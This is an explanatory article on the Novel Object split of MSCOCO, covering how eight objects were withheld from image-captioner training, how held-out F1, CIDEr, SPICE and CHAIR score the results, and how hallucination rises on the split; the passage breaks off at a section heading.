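# Captioning objects withheld from training: the Novel Object split of MSCOCO

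## What does withholding objects from a captioner's training test?

An image captioner is a model that writes a sentence describing a photograph. It usually learns from paired data, which consists of photographs and captions that people wrote for them. Those captions cover far fewer kinds of object than the world contains, so a captioner in everyday use will eventually receive a picture of something that none of its training captions mentioned. The Novel Object split reproduces that situation using MSCOCO, a large public collection of captioned photographs. It removes from the training set every image-caption pair that mentions a bottle, bus, couch, microwave, pizza, racket, suitcase or zebra, then tests the captioner on photographs that include those eight objects.

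Hendricks, Venugopalan and colleagues built the reduced training set in *Deep Compositional Captioning* (2015) to test whether a captioner could learn to name the missing objects from other sources. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues reused the set in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) to count how often captioners name things that are not in the picture.

Hendricks and colleagues include a zebra photograph among their examples. A captioner trained on all the captions, including those that mention zebras, produced "A zebra is grazing in a grassy area." A captioner trained without the zebra captions produced "Two giraffes are eating grass in the field." The second caption is fluent and correctly describes the grass and the grazing, but it misidentifies the animal, the main subject of the photograph.

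### The photographs and their captions

Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, collected 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes, mostly from Flickr. They chose 91 kinds of object that a four-year-old would recognise, and the 2014 release has labels for 80 of them. Paid workers marked which categories appear in each image and traced the outline of individual objects. To avoid pictures of single objects, the team searched for pairs such as "dog + car". An average MSCOCO image therefore shows 3.5 categories and 7.7 objects, and only about one image in ten shows a single category. Some objects regularly appear together, so a captioner can learn which objects co-occur as well as the objects themselves.

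Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, collected the captions afterwards, five per photograph, or 413,915 for the 82,783 training images. They asked writers to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details and use at least eight words. The captions are therefore summaries, and a bottle at the back of a kitchen may be outlined in the labels but missing from every caption.

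Animals are different. Chen and colleagues found that people tend to write "elephant" when one is in the picture, because pictures of elephants are fairly rare and no other word will do. The same presumably holds for zebras. If so, removing the captions that mention zebras removes nearly every captioned picture of one, and a captioner that calls zebras "giraffes" has made an error rather than chosen a looser word.

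### How a captioner of 2015 to 2018 writes a sentence

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, recounts that captioners of this period paired an image network with a recurrent language network and were trained on fairly small datasets. Current models start from millions or billions of image-text pairs from the web. The smaller datasets made it practical for an experimenter to find and remove every caption containing a given word.

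Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, give the basic design. An encoder, which is a convolutional neural network already trained to classify images, turns the photograph into a list of numbers. A decoder then writes the caption one word at a time. The decoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory that carries information from one word to the next. At each step it computes a score s(w) for every word w in a fixed vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

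p(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σᵥ exp(s(v)), where v runs over the whole vocabulary.

The chosen word goes back into the decoder as input for the next step, and the caption ends when the decoder emits a special stop word. The probability of a caption is the product of the probabilities of its words.

A captioner of this kind cannot write a word that is not in its vocabulary. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016), for instance, dropped every word that occurred fewer than five times in the training data, leaving 10,096 words. A vocabulary built this way after removing the zebra captions would not include "zebra".

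Greedy decoding picks the most probable word at every step, which can commit the captioner early to a poor sentence. The usual remedy is beam search, which keeps the k best partial sentences, extends each by one word, keeps the k best results, and repeats. Vinyals and colleagues used k = 20 and found that k = 1 lowered their score by about two points on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human captions. A wider beam helps only with sentences the model already gives a reasonable probability, so it does little for a word whose probability is close to zero.

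In the *Show and Tell* design, the decoder receives the image once, as a single vector. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) added attention, which lets the decoder use different parts of the image for different words. Its encoder supplies a vector vᵢ for each region i, and at step t the decoder receives a weighted average, Σᵢ αᵢₜvᵢ. The weights αᵢₜ sum to one and depend on the words written so far. When the next word is likely to name an animal, most of the weight can go to the region containing the animal.

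Early attention models divided the image into a uniform grid. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) instead took its regions from an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object and assigns it a class label. In the detector it used, Faster R-CNN, a small network proposes boxes that seem to hold an object, and later layers refine each box and compute probabilities for the class labels. The captioner keeps only the boxes' feature vectors, so a label such as "zebra" does not reach the decoder.

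### Why recognising a zebra does not put the word in the caption

It would be natural to suppose that the captioner wrote "giraffes" because it could not tell a zebra from a giraffe. The model of Hendricks and colleagues shows that the trouble lies elsewhere, because it keeps recognition and writing in separate parts. A classifier, trained on labelled images that include the eight withheld objects, outputs a list f_I of probabilities that particular concepts are present in the picture. A language model, trained on text alone, outputs features f_L that reflect the words so far. The captioner combines the two:

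p = softmax(f_I W_I + f_L W_L + b)

The matrix W_L links the preceding words to the next word and can be trained on plain text alone. Training W_I, which links the image's contents to the next word, requires images paired with captions. For the classifier's "zebra" output to raise the score of the word "zebra", one entry of W_I has to grow. That entry grows only on the examples the split withholds, which are photographs where the classifier detects a zebra and the caption contains the word.

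Standard cross-entropy training makes the problem worse. It adjusts the model to assign high probability to each word of the human caption, given the image and the correct preceding words. The loss for one caption is −Σₜ log p(wₜ), where wₜ is the correct word at position t. At each position, a training step raises the score of wₜ in proportion to 1 − p(wₜ) and lowers the score of every other word w in proportion to p(w). "Zebra" is never the correct word in the reduced data, so paired training can only lower its score, while many photographs of large animals on grass raise the score of "giraffe".

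Hendricks and colleagues score captioners by held-out F1, which rewards naming a withheld object in the right images and penalises naming it in the wrong ones. Before they added a remedy, their own model scored 0 out of 100, as did LRCN, an established captioner that they trained on the same data. With all the captions restored, their model averaged 54.81 across the eight objects.

The way training works nearly guarantees a score of 0, so that score shouldn't be read as a surprising weakness of the two models. The split can measure how much outside information, and what kind of mechanism, a captioner needs to score above 0. It also shows, under controlled conditions, what a captioner writes while it still scores 0.

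### What the usual scores compare

Held-out F1 was necessary because ordinary caption scores barely reflect whether a captioner names the withheld objects. On those classes, the model of Hendricks and colleagues had a METEOR score of 23.98 when trained with captions for the eight objects. Trained without them, it never named the objects but still scored 19.9, more than four fifths as high.

METEOR, as Chen and colleagues describe it, matches the words of the generated caption to those of a human reference caption, counting synonyms, shared word stems and paraphrases as matches. It then combines precision (how much of the generated caption has a match) with recall (how much of the reference has one), and lowers the score when the matching words fall in scattered fragments.

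*CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) introduces a metric of the same name that measures how well a generated caption agrees with the consensus of the human captions. The metric splits each caption into phrases of one to four words and gives less weight to phrases that appear in the captions of more images, so "zebra" counts for much more than "standing on top of". The score is the average similarity between the weighted phrases of the generated caption and those of each human caption.

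Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, argued that overlapping phrases are a poor guide to meaning. For example, the MSCOCO captions "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" receive a high similarity score because they share wording. The SPICE metric instead parses each caption into objects, attributes and relations, such as (girl), (girl, young) and (girl, on top of, court), and computes an F-score over the matches. On entries to the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge, its correlation with human judgements was 0.88, compared with 0.53 for METEOR and 0.43 for CIDEr.

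All three scores compare sentences only with other sentences, not with the image. This became more important once researchers began training captioners directly on the scores. In cross-entropy training, the decoder receives the correct preceding words, but in use it receives its own, including any mistakes. The self-critical training of Rennie and colleagues avoids this mismatch by having the model write whole captions during training. It samples one caption, computes its CIDEr, and subtracts the CIDEr of the model's greedy caption for the same image. It then makes the sampled words more probable if the difference is positive and less probable if negative. The method raised the best CIDEr on the MSCOCO test server from 104.9 to 114.7.

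Chen and colleagues scored captions written by people on the same server and got 85.4 against five references and 91.0 against forty. The captioner's higher score more likely came from being very good at the phrasing on which several people agree than from describing photographs better than people did.

Self-critical training doesn't help the model learn to say "zebra" either. The model will almost never sample a word whose probability is near zero, so the reward can't reinforce it, and the reference captions in the reduced training set don't contain the word anyway. Rohrbach and colleagues found that training on CIDEr often makes captioners name more absent objects, and they suspect that CIDEr penalises such errors too lightly. In one of their examples, the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" scored 0.87 on CIDEr and 0.22 on SPICE, although the picture had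 no bench in it. A correct caption that ended at the phone scored only 0.54 and 0.13. METEOR gave the correct caption a slightly higher score, 0.26 to 0.23.

### Omission, substitution and addition

A captioner that lacks the word for an object can make several kinds of errors, which differ in how harmful they are and in which scores detect them.

In an omission, the caption leaves out the object. Hendricks and colleagues trained a captioner without pizza captions, and it gave a photograph of a pizza the vague but true caption "A plate of food with a glass of wine."

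In substitution, the captioner names a familiar object instead of the withheld one, as with the giraffes. This makes the caption false, but held-out F1 counts it the same way as the plate of food caption, because both omit the right word.

In an addition error, the caption names an object that is not in the image, without substituting it for one that is. The bench is an example. Hendricks and colleagues report another from a later version of their model, which had learned the word "snorkel" and wrote "A woman in a snorkel is holding a surfboard." They list the surfboard as a hallucinated object and note that the model often added surfboards to beach scenes. Held-out F1 counts the use of "snorkel" as a success even though the caption wrongly includes a surfboard.

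Object hallucination means naming an object that is not in the image, whether by substitution or addition. Rohrbach and colleagues built a measure called CHAIR to count it. They consider it worse than omission because a caption is a summary, and nobody expects a summary to list everything. They also cite a movie-description challenge in which human judges cared more about correctness than specific detail.

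### Who depends on the captions

A sighted reader who sees "two giraffes" under a picture of zebras can tell that the caption is wrong. Blind people who use captions in place of the picture can't check them this way, and some would rather have less information if they can rely on it. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, asked six blind or visually impaired Twitter users about this choice. One woman said she would be more confident sharing a post if its caption held less information but was right, while two of the men preferred more detail, even if it was sometimes wrong. The study therefore suggests that some blind users, but not all, prefer correctness to detail. Rohrbach and colleagues, who cite it, also say that preferences vary.

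The six participants tended to explain odd captions instead of doubting them, even though the researchers had warned them that a computer wrote the captions and that some would be mistaken. This is more worrying than the preferences they stated. For example, a photograph of Hillary Clinton walking on stage, posted with a line about the best days not being behind us, was captioned as a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant made sense of the message by deciding that the skateboarder must be an older man. In a follow-up experiment with 100 visually impaired people, wording that stressed the chance of error made participants somewhat less trusting of captions that did not fit the post.

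Captions have improved a great deal since then, but the trust problem remains. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used an app built on GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Across 551 diary entries, the app's descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 1.96 for a captioner in the team's earlier study. However, 22.2% of its answers to follow-up questions were incorrect. Some errors were small but serious, such as giving a medicine dose as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Participants still rated the app 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness. According to *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of product captions for blind and low-vision people, most platforms offer few aids for spotting such errors, such as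 a confidence rating or a second candidate description.

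## How was the split built, and how is it scored?

Hendricks and colleagues chose the eight withheld objects so that each would resemble something that still appears in the training captions. This choice affects both how hard the test is and how to interpret its scores.

### Choosing the eight objects

They started from the 80 labelled MSCOCO categories and represented the name of each by a word2vec vector. Word2vec is a small neural network that learns a list of numbers for every word by predicting words from their neighbours in ordinary text. The team trained theirs on Wikipedia and two large collections of British English. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v measures how alike the words are in use:

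cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The team grouped the 80 vectors into clusters and withheld one object from each. That implies eight clusters, averaging ten objects each. In *Captioning Images with Diverse Objects*, Venugopalan, Mooney and colleagues (2016) reused the training set and specified that the clustering used cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

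The split withholds only one object from each cluster, so captions of similar objects stay in the training set. The paired data no longer contain the word "zebra", but they still contain many captions about giraffes, which appear in similar fields and do similar things. Similarly, captions about refrigerators remain when microwaves are withheld. This makes the test easier, because a sentence that suits a giraffe usually suits a zebra too, so a method that can find the right noun needs to do little else to complete the caption.

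Agrawal, Desai and colleagues (2018), who introduced the much larger *nocaps* benchmark, object that the eight classes were "deliberately selected to be highly similar to existing ones", and they call the dataset a proof of concept. The objection is fair if the aim is to predict how a captioner will handle everyday photographs, where a new object may not closely resemble anything in the training captions. Two of their examples, an accordion and a dolphin, have no obvious stand-in among the MSCOCO categories.

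Word2vec measures how people use words, and words used together don't always name similar things. When Hendricks and colleagues looked for the known word closest to each withheld one, they got "giraffe" for "zebra" but "tennis" for "racket" and "stop" for "bus". When training does include a similar object, the captioner can mistake the withheld object for it, as when it called zebras giraffes. The clustering therefore probably makes substitution errors more common for the same reason that it makes correct naming easier.

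The results don't depend entirely on these eight objects. Venugopalan and colleagues retrained their captioner with a different eight withheld (bed, book, carrot, elephant, spoon, toilet, truck and umbrella). Its average F1 on the held-out objects was 45.80, compared with 48.79 for the original eight. Scores varied widely between objects in both sets, and in the second they ranged from 2.70 for spoon to 85.35 for elephant.

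### How many images the split removes

The training set excludes an image if any of its five captions mentions one of the eight objects.

Published figures for the size of this cut differ. Venugopalan and colleagues put it at about 10% of the image-caption pairs. Anderson, Gould and Johnson (2018), in *Partially-Supervised Image Captioning*, report a drop from 83,000 images to 70,000 when synonyms and plurals count as mentions. *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search* (2016) gives the exact numbers as 82,783 and 70,194, a loss of 12,589 images, or 15.2%.

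None of these papers explains the difference, but there are two likely reasons. A filter that looks only for the eight words would keep an image whose captions all say "sofa", while a filter that includes synonyms would remove it. One figure may also count images and the other captions. The 12,589 images have about 63,000 captions, some of which don't name the object and instead say "animals" or "a tennis player". If two thirds do name it, about 42,000 captions mention a held-out object, which is 10% of the 413,915 in the training set, so both figures could describe the same cut.

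The filter checks only captions, so a photograph containing a bottle stays in training if no caption mentions the bottle. The captioner learns from such photographs to describe a kitchen and leave the bottle out. Demirel, Cinbis and Ikizler-Cinbis (2019) used a stricter rule in *Image Captioning with Unseen Objects*, keeping only training images with no labelled instance of the eight objects.

### One training set, two test sets

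Hendricks and colleagues randomly halved the 40,504 MSCOCO validation images. They tuned their models on one half and reported results on the other 20,252 images. This is held-out COCO, the version researchers usually use to compare methods for naming new objects. Some papers report scores on the tuning half instead, but the choice of half seems to matter little. One captioner from Anderson and colleagues had a held-out F1 of 63.4 on the tuning half and 63.0 on the test half.

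Rohrbach and colleagues trained on the same reduced set but tested on different images, and named this combination the Novel Object split. Their test images come from the Karpathy split, the standard division of MSCOCO for captioning research. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) lists the Karpathy split as 82,000 training, 5,000 validation and 5,000 test images. The test images also come from the MSCOCO validation set, so none of them appears in the reduced training set.

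Rohrbach and colleagues were already using the Karpathy test set to evaluate captioners trained on all the captions. Using it again let them train the same model design on the full and reduced training sets, test both versions on the same 5,000 pictures, and compare how often each named objects that were not in the picture.

Most of those images don't involve any of the eight objects. If captions mention the objects as often in the test data as in the training data, about 760 of the 5,000 Karpathy test images and about 3,100 of the 20,252 in held-out COCO involve one. An average over the whole Karpathy test set therefore mainly reflects performance on familiar scenes.

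### In-domain and out-of-domain scores

Researchers who use held-out COCO divide the test images into two groups so that familiar scenes don't dominate the result. An image is out-of-domain if at least one of its reference captions mentions a held-out object, and in-domain otherwise. They compute CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE scores separately for each group.

Out-of-domain scores are macro-averaged. Each of the eight objects is scored separately, and these scores are averaged with equal weight, however many test images each object has. CIDEr gives extra weight to rare phrases. If those weights were computed on out-of-domain images alone, "zebra" would lose weight because it would be fairly common there. *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search* therefore computes the weights over the entire test set, and Anderson and colleagues do the same.

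The division shows clearly where withholding captions hurts performance. Both papers trained an ordinary captioner once on all the captions and once on the reduced set. The 2016 paper used LRCN, which Hendricks and colleagues had also tested, and Anderson and colleagues used the bottom-up and top-down attention model (Up-Down).

| Captioner | Training captions | Out-of-domain CIDEr | In-domain CIDEr |
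|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | all | 93.8 | 91.7 |
| LRCN | reduced | 57.7 | 93.0 |
| Up-Down | all | 111.5 | 109.5 |
| Up-Down | reduced | 69.5 | 108.6 |

Both captioners' CIDEr scores fell by almost two fifths on out-of-domain images but barely fell on in-domain ones. Training on 15% fewer images therefore did little harm, and the loss came from missing the eight objects. The in-domain score is also useful for checking new methods, since a captioner could learn to name zebras but get worse at describing everything else.

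CIDEr falls much more than METEOR when the words are missing, and METEOR again kept about four fifths of its value. Some older scores hardly change. Demirel and colleagues compared a captioner that could not name any of the eight objects with a version that could, and held-out F1 rose from 0 to 29.8. BLEU-4, which counts matching phrases of up to four words, rose only from 24.4 to 24.5, and ROUGE-L, which also measures overlapping wording, rose from 48.2 to 48.9. METEOR and SPICE changed somewhat more, and the researchers tentatively suggest this is because both can match synonyms.

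### Held-out F1, with a worked example

Held-out F1 checks directly whether the captioner named the object. For one object, say the zebra, it compares two yes-or-no facts about each test image: whether the generated caption mentions a zebra, and whether any of the human reference captions does. One mention is enough in both cases. The comparison gives three counts:

- TP (true positives): images where the generated caption and at least one reference mention the object.
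- FP (false positives): images where the generated caption mentions it and no reference does.
- FN (false negatives): images where at least one reference mentions it and the generated caption does not.

Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of the captioner's mentions that the references support. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of the images with a reference mention in which the captioner also mentions the object. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

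F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Held-out F1 is the plain average of this number over the eight objects, usually multiplied by 100.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 test images have a reference caption that mentions a zebra. The captioner writes "zebra" for 320 of them and for 30 other images. That gives 320 true positives, 30 false positives and 80 false negatives. Precision is 320/350, or 91.4%, and recall is 320/400, or 80%. F1 is 640/750, or 85.3%.

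Now suppose that 500 images have a reference that mentions a bottle, and the captioner writes "bottle" for 60 of them and for 20 other images. Precision is 75%, but recall is only 12%, and F1 is 120/580, or 20.7%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a captioner can't get a good score by naming an object only when its confidence is high, or by naming it for every image. If these were the only two objects, the final score would be the average of their F1 scores, 53.0, which is far from both.

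The formula excludes images where neither the caption nor the references mention the object. Almost every test image lacks a zebra, so if these images counted, a captioner that never wrote "zebra" would get a nearly perfect score instead of 0.

It is unclear whether F1 counts false positives on in-domain images. The 2016 constrained beam search paper describes F1 as a score on the out-of-domain test data. If only those images count, a captioner is not penalized for writing "zebra" under an in-domain photograph of horses in a field. Hendricks and colleagues describe false positives without this limit.

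### What counts as a good score

Hendricks and colleagues trained their own model with all the captions restored, and its score on each object is a more realistic target than a perfect 100. The table compares these scores with those of their finished method, the Deep Compositional Captioner. For the eight objects, that method was trained only on captions not paired with photographs, and it reused what it had learned about similar words.

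| Object | F1, trained on all captions | F1, Deep Compositional Captioner |
|---|---|---|
| zebra | 91.02 | 79.88 |
| pizza | 77.07 | 64.59 |
| bus | 72.07 | 29.79 |
| couch | 50.60 | 45.87 |
| suitcase | 46.50 | 13.16 |
| microwave | 39.48 | 28.09 |
| racket | 38.52 | 52.24 |
| bottle | 23.20 | 4.63 |
| average | 54.81 | 39.78 |

The fully trained model scored only 23.20 on bottles, even though it had plenty of captioned examples to learn from. Small objects are harder to recognise, but the scoring rule probably also contributes. An image counts as positive if even one of five people mentioned the bottle. If exactly one person did so in every positive image, a captioner that copied one of the five human captions at random would have a precision of 100%, since every mention has a matching reference, but a recall of 20% and an F1 of only 33. The same strategy would score close to 100 for zebras,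 which nearly everyone mentions.

Raw scores therefore mean little without the fully trained model's score for the same object. The Deep Compositional Captioner scored about the same on buses (29.79) and microwaves (28.09), but its bus score was only 41% of the fully trained model's, compared with 71% for microwaves.

*Decoupled Novel Object Captioner* (2018) reports F1 for six objects that stayed in the reduced training set: bear, cat, dog, elephant, horse and motorcycle. LRCN averaged 64.62 on them, with a low of 53.62 for dogs, even though five of the six are animals, which people tend to name. A method that scored in the sixties on withheld objects would name them about as reliably as an ordinary captioner of the time named familiar ones.

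The fully trained score used for comparison also rises as captioners improve. Trained on all the captions, LRCN reached 59.4 with one image encoder and 60.0 with a stronger one, while the Up-Down model reached 69.0 on the tuning half. A method built on Up-Down that scored 60 would at least match fully trained LRCN, a 2015 model, but fall well short of fully trained Up-Down.

### The racket, and what F1 misses

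The racket row looks like a mistake because a captioner trained without any photographs paired with "racket" captions scored 52.24, higher than the 38.52 of one trained with all of those pairs.

The likely explanation is that a good caption for a tennis photograph often doesn't need the word "racket". Many people write that a man is playing tennis, and a model trained on their captions learns to write that too. If one of the five references mentions the racket, F1 counts the model's caption as a miss. The Deep Compositional Captioner based its use of "racket" on "tennis", so it put "racket" where "tennis" would go. Venugopalan and colleagues reproduce one result: "A man playing a racket on a court." F1 counts this caption as a success, although it is obviously wrong.

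F1 is just as lenient about repetition. Hendricks and colleagues print the caption "A table with many bottle of bottle", which counts as a hit for "bottle" as long as a reference caption mentions one. Bad grammar or descriptions of things that aren't in the picture don't affect the score in the rest of the sentence. This is why papers report F1 with METEOR or CIDEr, although those metrics are also poor at detecting a false object in an otherwise conventional sentence.

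Spelling causes a different problem. *NOC-REK* (Vo, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2022) reached an F1 of 81.1 on rackets, far above the fully trained model of 2015. Its CIDEr scores beat an earlier method's for seven of the eight objects but were lower for rackets, at 89.1 against 103.9. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between "racket" and "racquet" in the generated and human captions. CIDEr treats the two spellings as different words, so a correct caption can lose credit for its most heavily weighted word.

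Synonyms raise the same question for F1. Hendricks and colleagues define a hit as a mention of the held-out word, so, read literally, "sofa" does not count as a mention of "couch". That could be part of why their fully trained model scored only 50.60 on couches, even though they are large and common.

A lead of two or three points between published scores deserves little trust, because it may come from the decoding method or from how the papers reported the scores. Venugopalan and colleagues report that their captioner scores 55.31 on rackets and 48.79 on average. The 2016 constrained beam search paper lists the same captioner at 68.1 on rackets and 49.1 on average, although the eight scores in its table average 50.4. *Decoupled Novel Object Captioner* lists versions of the captioner that average 50.97 and 51.85. Venugopalan and colleagues got their 48.79 by sampling 25 sentences and keeping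 one, while beam search with a width of 1 gave the same model 50.51.

### Taking the positives from object labels

All the F1 scores above, except those of Demirel and colleagues, use the human captions to determine which objects are in the picture. Those captions are incomplete. If a model correctly mentions a bottle that all five writers left out, the mention counts as a false positive and lowers the model's precision.

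Demirel and colleagues instead take the positives from MSCOCO's object labels. An image is positive for "bottle" if it contains at least one labelled bottle, whether or not any reference caption mentions it. A caption that correctly mentions a bottle is therefore always scored as correct. However, the captioner is also expected to mention bottles at the back of a kitchen, which is odd to expect of a summary. The change should matter most for objects that people often leave out of captions, and very little for objects they usually mention, such as zebras.

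Their captioner scored 2.4 on bottles and 75.4 on zebras. It isn't possible to tell how much of that gap comes from the scoring rule, because the captioner's object detector was also very poor at finding bottles. Their results table lists these scores beside caption-based scores from other papers, although the two are different measures.

For their hallucination measure, CHAIR, Rohrbach and colleagues counted an object as present in an image if it appeared in either the labels or any of the reference captions.

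## How much does hallucination rise on the split, and why?

When Rohrbach and colleagues withheld the eight objects from the training data of a captioner called TopDown, the share of its captions that named an absent object rose from 8.4% to 12.1%. The strength of this evidence depends on what their measure, CHAIR, counts as an absent object and on what else differed between the two training sets.

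### How CHAIR identifies an absent object

CHAIR stands for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. CHAIRs is calculated over sentences and CHAIRi over individual mentions of objects, or "instances":

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIRi = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

Lower is better for both. The caption about a woman on a phone, sitting on a bench, mentions three objects (woman, phone and bench). The bench isn't in the image, so a third of the caption's object mentions are hallucinated.

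CHAIR covers only the 80 labelled MSCOCO categories. The code that Rohrbach and colleagues released splits a caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks up each word in a list of synonyms adapted from *Neural Baby Talk* (2018). "Player" counts as a person, "futon" as a couch and "luggage" as a suitcase. The code ignores any word that isn't on the list. A few extra rules handle misleading phrases, so that "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog and the "baby" in "baby zebra" doesn't count as a person.

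CHAIR accepts an object that appears in either the reference captions or the object labels, because the captions leave out many objects and the labels have gaps too. For example, MSCOCO labels dining tables, but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables, which have no label. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one source gave higher hallucination rates, because it counted correct mentions as errors.

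### Four captions scored by hand

These four captions are invented:

| Photograph | Caption | Listed objects mentioned | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| zebras in a field | Two giraffes standing in a field | giraffe | giraffe |
| zebras in a field | Some animals standing in a field | none | none |
| a pizza on a table | A plate of food on a table with a fork | table, fork | fork |
| a man on a skateboard | A man riding a skateboard | person, skateboard | none |

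Two of the four captions contain a hallucinated object, so CHAIRs is 50%. The captions mention five listed objects, two of which are absent from the images, so CHAIRi is 40%.

"Giraffe" is on the list and "animal" isn't, so only the zebra caption that says "giraffe" counts as an error. This is reasonable because "animals" is correct. But a captioner could get a perfect score of 0 by never using a more specific word, so CHAIR needs to be read alongside a score that rewards naming objects.

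The list also misses some wrong words. *Partially-Supervised Novel Object Captioning Using Context from Paired Data* (Bujimalla, Subedar and Tickoo, 2022) prints one caption for each of the eight withheld objects, written by an Up-Down captioner trained on the reduced set. The captioner called a couch a "bed", a microwave a "tv" and a suitcase a "bowl". CHAIR would count all three as hallucinations unless the picture also contained those things. It would not count "pie" for a pizza or "glass" for a bottle, because neither word is on the list, although "wine glass" is. Nor would it count "animals" for zebras or a caption that left out a racket. The last caption calls a bus a "car", which CHAIR would not count as a hallucination if there were a car anywhere in the picture.

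CHAIR would therefore detect three or four of the eight failures. The team chose the examples to show what their method improved, so the examples don't give a reliable rate. They do show that a captioner can misname a withheld object without raising its CHAIR score.

### The result for TopDown

TopDown uses the attention design of the Up-Down captioner, but takes its image features from a uniform grid instead of regions chosen by an object detector. With the reduced training set, its CHAIRs on the 5,000 Karpathy test images was 12.1% instead of 8.4%, and its CHAIRi was 9.1% instead of 6.0%, as Rohrbach and colleagues report. (Their main results table gives the lower CHAIRi figure as 6.1%.)

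That is a rise from about 420 captions with a hallucinated object to about 605. The choice of test images is unlikely to explain the increase, since the standard error of each percentage is only about half a point. A second training run might have given somewhat different numbers, but the paper reports only one result for each training set.

CHAIRi can rise even when a captioner names no more absent objects than before. If it writes "animal" where it used to write "zebra", it loses a correct mention, and its existing errors become a larger share of the remaining mentions. This may partly explain why CHAIRi rose by about 50% while CHAIRs rose by 44%.

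The decoding method also affects the hallucination rate. TopDown's CHAIRs on the Karpathy test set is 10.8% with greedy decoding and 8.4% with a beam of 5. The paper says it uses a beam of 5, so the Novel Object result presumably does too. If that result used greedy decoding instead, most of the apparent rise would come from decoding.

The paper gives the split only a few sentences. It presents TopDown as an example of a substantial increase in hallucination, which suggests that the team also tested other captioners, but it gives no numbers for them. It doesn't report results separately for images with withheld objects. The released scripts reproduce the Karpathy and Robust results but don't run anything on the Novel Object split.

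### The reduced training set is much smaller

The larger problem is that the two training sets differ in more than the eight objects. Hendricks and colleagues started with the 82,783 official MSCOCO training images and cut them to 70,194. Researchers who use the Karpathy split usually train on all 82,783 plus the 30,504 validation images that the split doesn't reserve for tuning or testing, for a total of 113,287.

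Rohrbach and colleagues don't say how many images they used for the Karpathy training set, but 113,287 is more likely than the 82,000 given in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*. They trained TopDown with a public code library that Biten, Gomez and Karatzas later used in *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2022), which gives the figure of 113,287.

If so, the captioner trained on the reduced set saw 38% fewer images, not 15% fewer. Hendricks and colleagues removed 12,589 of the 43,093 missing images because their captions mentioned a withheld object. The other 30,504 were missing because the team kept all the validation images for tuning and testing. If about 15% of those images also had captions that mentioned a withheld object, as in the training set, then roughly 26,000 of the missing images had no such caption.

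A captioner with less training data might hallucinate more on any photograph. In the earlier comparisons, CIDEr on in-domain images barely fell when the training set shrank by 15%, which is some evidence against this. But the cut here is 38%, and CIDEr is a poor guide to hallucination. A better control would be to train TopDown on 70,194 images drawn at random from the Karpathy training set. If its CHAIRs stayed near 8.4%, the missing objects would be the likely cause of the rise.

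### How large could the rise be on images of withheld objects?

An average over all 5,000 test images could hide a much larger rise on the few that involve a withheld object. A simple calculation illustrates how large that rise might be, though it doesn't measure it.

*ECOL-R* (2021), which presents a method for naming withheld objects, lists 15,131 out-of-domain reference captions among the 101,319 in the held-out COCO test set, or 14.9%. If the Karpathy test set has the same share, about 747 of its images are out-of-domain. Suppose that TopDown's hallucination rate didn't change at all on the other images. The whole rise of 3.7 points would then come from these 747, and their rate would have to rise by

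3.7 / 0.149 ≈ 25 percentage points.

If they started at the average of 8.4%, they would end at about 33%, so about one in three captions of these images would name an object that isn't in the image.

If half the rise instead came from the smaller training set and affected all images equally, the rate on out-of-domain images would be about 23%. If the whole rise were spread evenly, that rate would be 12.1%, the same as on other images. The published averages fit all three cases.

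The examples from Bujimalla and colleagues make the higher figures believable, since CHAIR would count three or four of those eight captions as errors. A breakdown by type of image would show whether those figures are right, and would need only the generated captions and the existing code.

### Hallucination on the Robust split

Rohrbach and colleagues also tested four captioners, all trained with cross-entropy, on the Robust split. Every object in this split appears in training, but its test images contain new pairs of objects. FC receives the whole image as a single vector before generating the caption, and Att2In uses a simpler form of attention than TopDown.

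| Captioner | CHAIRs, Karpathy | CHAIRs, Robust | CHAIRi, Karpathy | CHAIRi, Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 15.4 | 21.3 | 11.0 | 15.3 |
| Att2In | 10.8 | 14.1 | 7.9 | 10.1 |
| TopDown | 8.4 | 11.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Neural Baby Talk | 7.4 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.2 |

Hallucination rose by roughly a third for the first three. A smaller training set can't explain this, because *Neural Baby Talk* reports 110,234 training images for the Robust split, which is 97% of the larger Karpathy figure. But the test images also differ, so some of the rise could come from harder photographs. The Novel Object comparison has the opposite weakness, since it keeps the test images the same but shrinks the training set. Hallucination rose in both comparisons, which makes it more likely that unfamiliar content is at least partly responsible.

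Neural Baby Talk is the exception, but its result isn't a fair comparison. This captioner fills gaps in its sentences with the names of objects that a detector has found. Rohrbach and colleagues had no separate detector for the Robust split, so they used one that had already trained on test images from the split, with their objects labelled. They point this out and include the score only for completeness.

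### Does the error come from the image or from the words?

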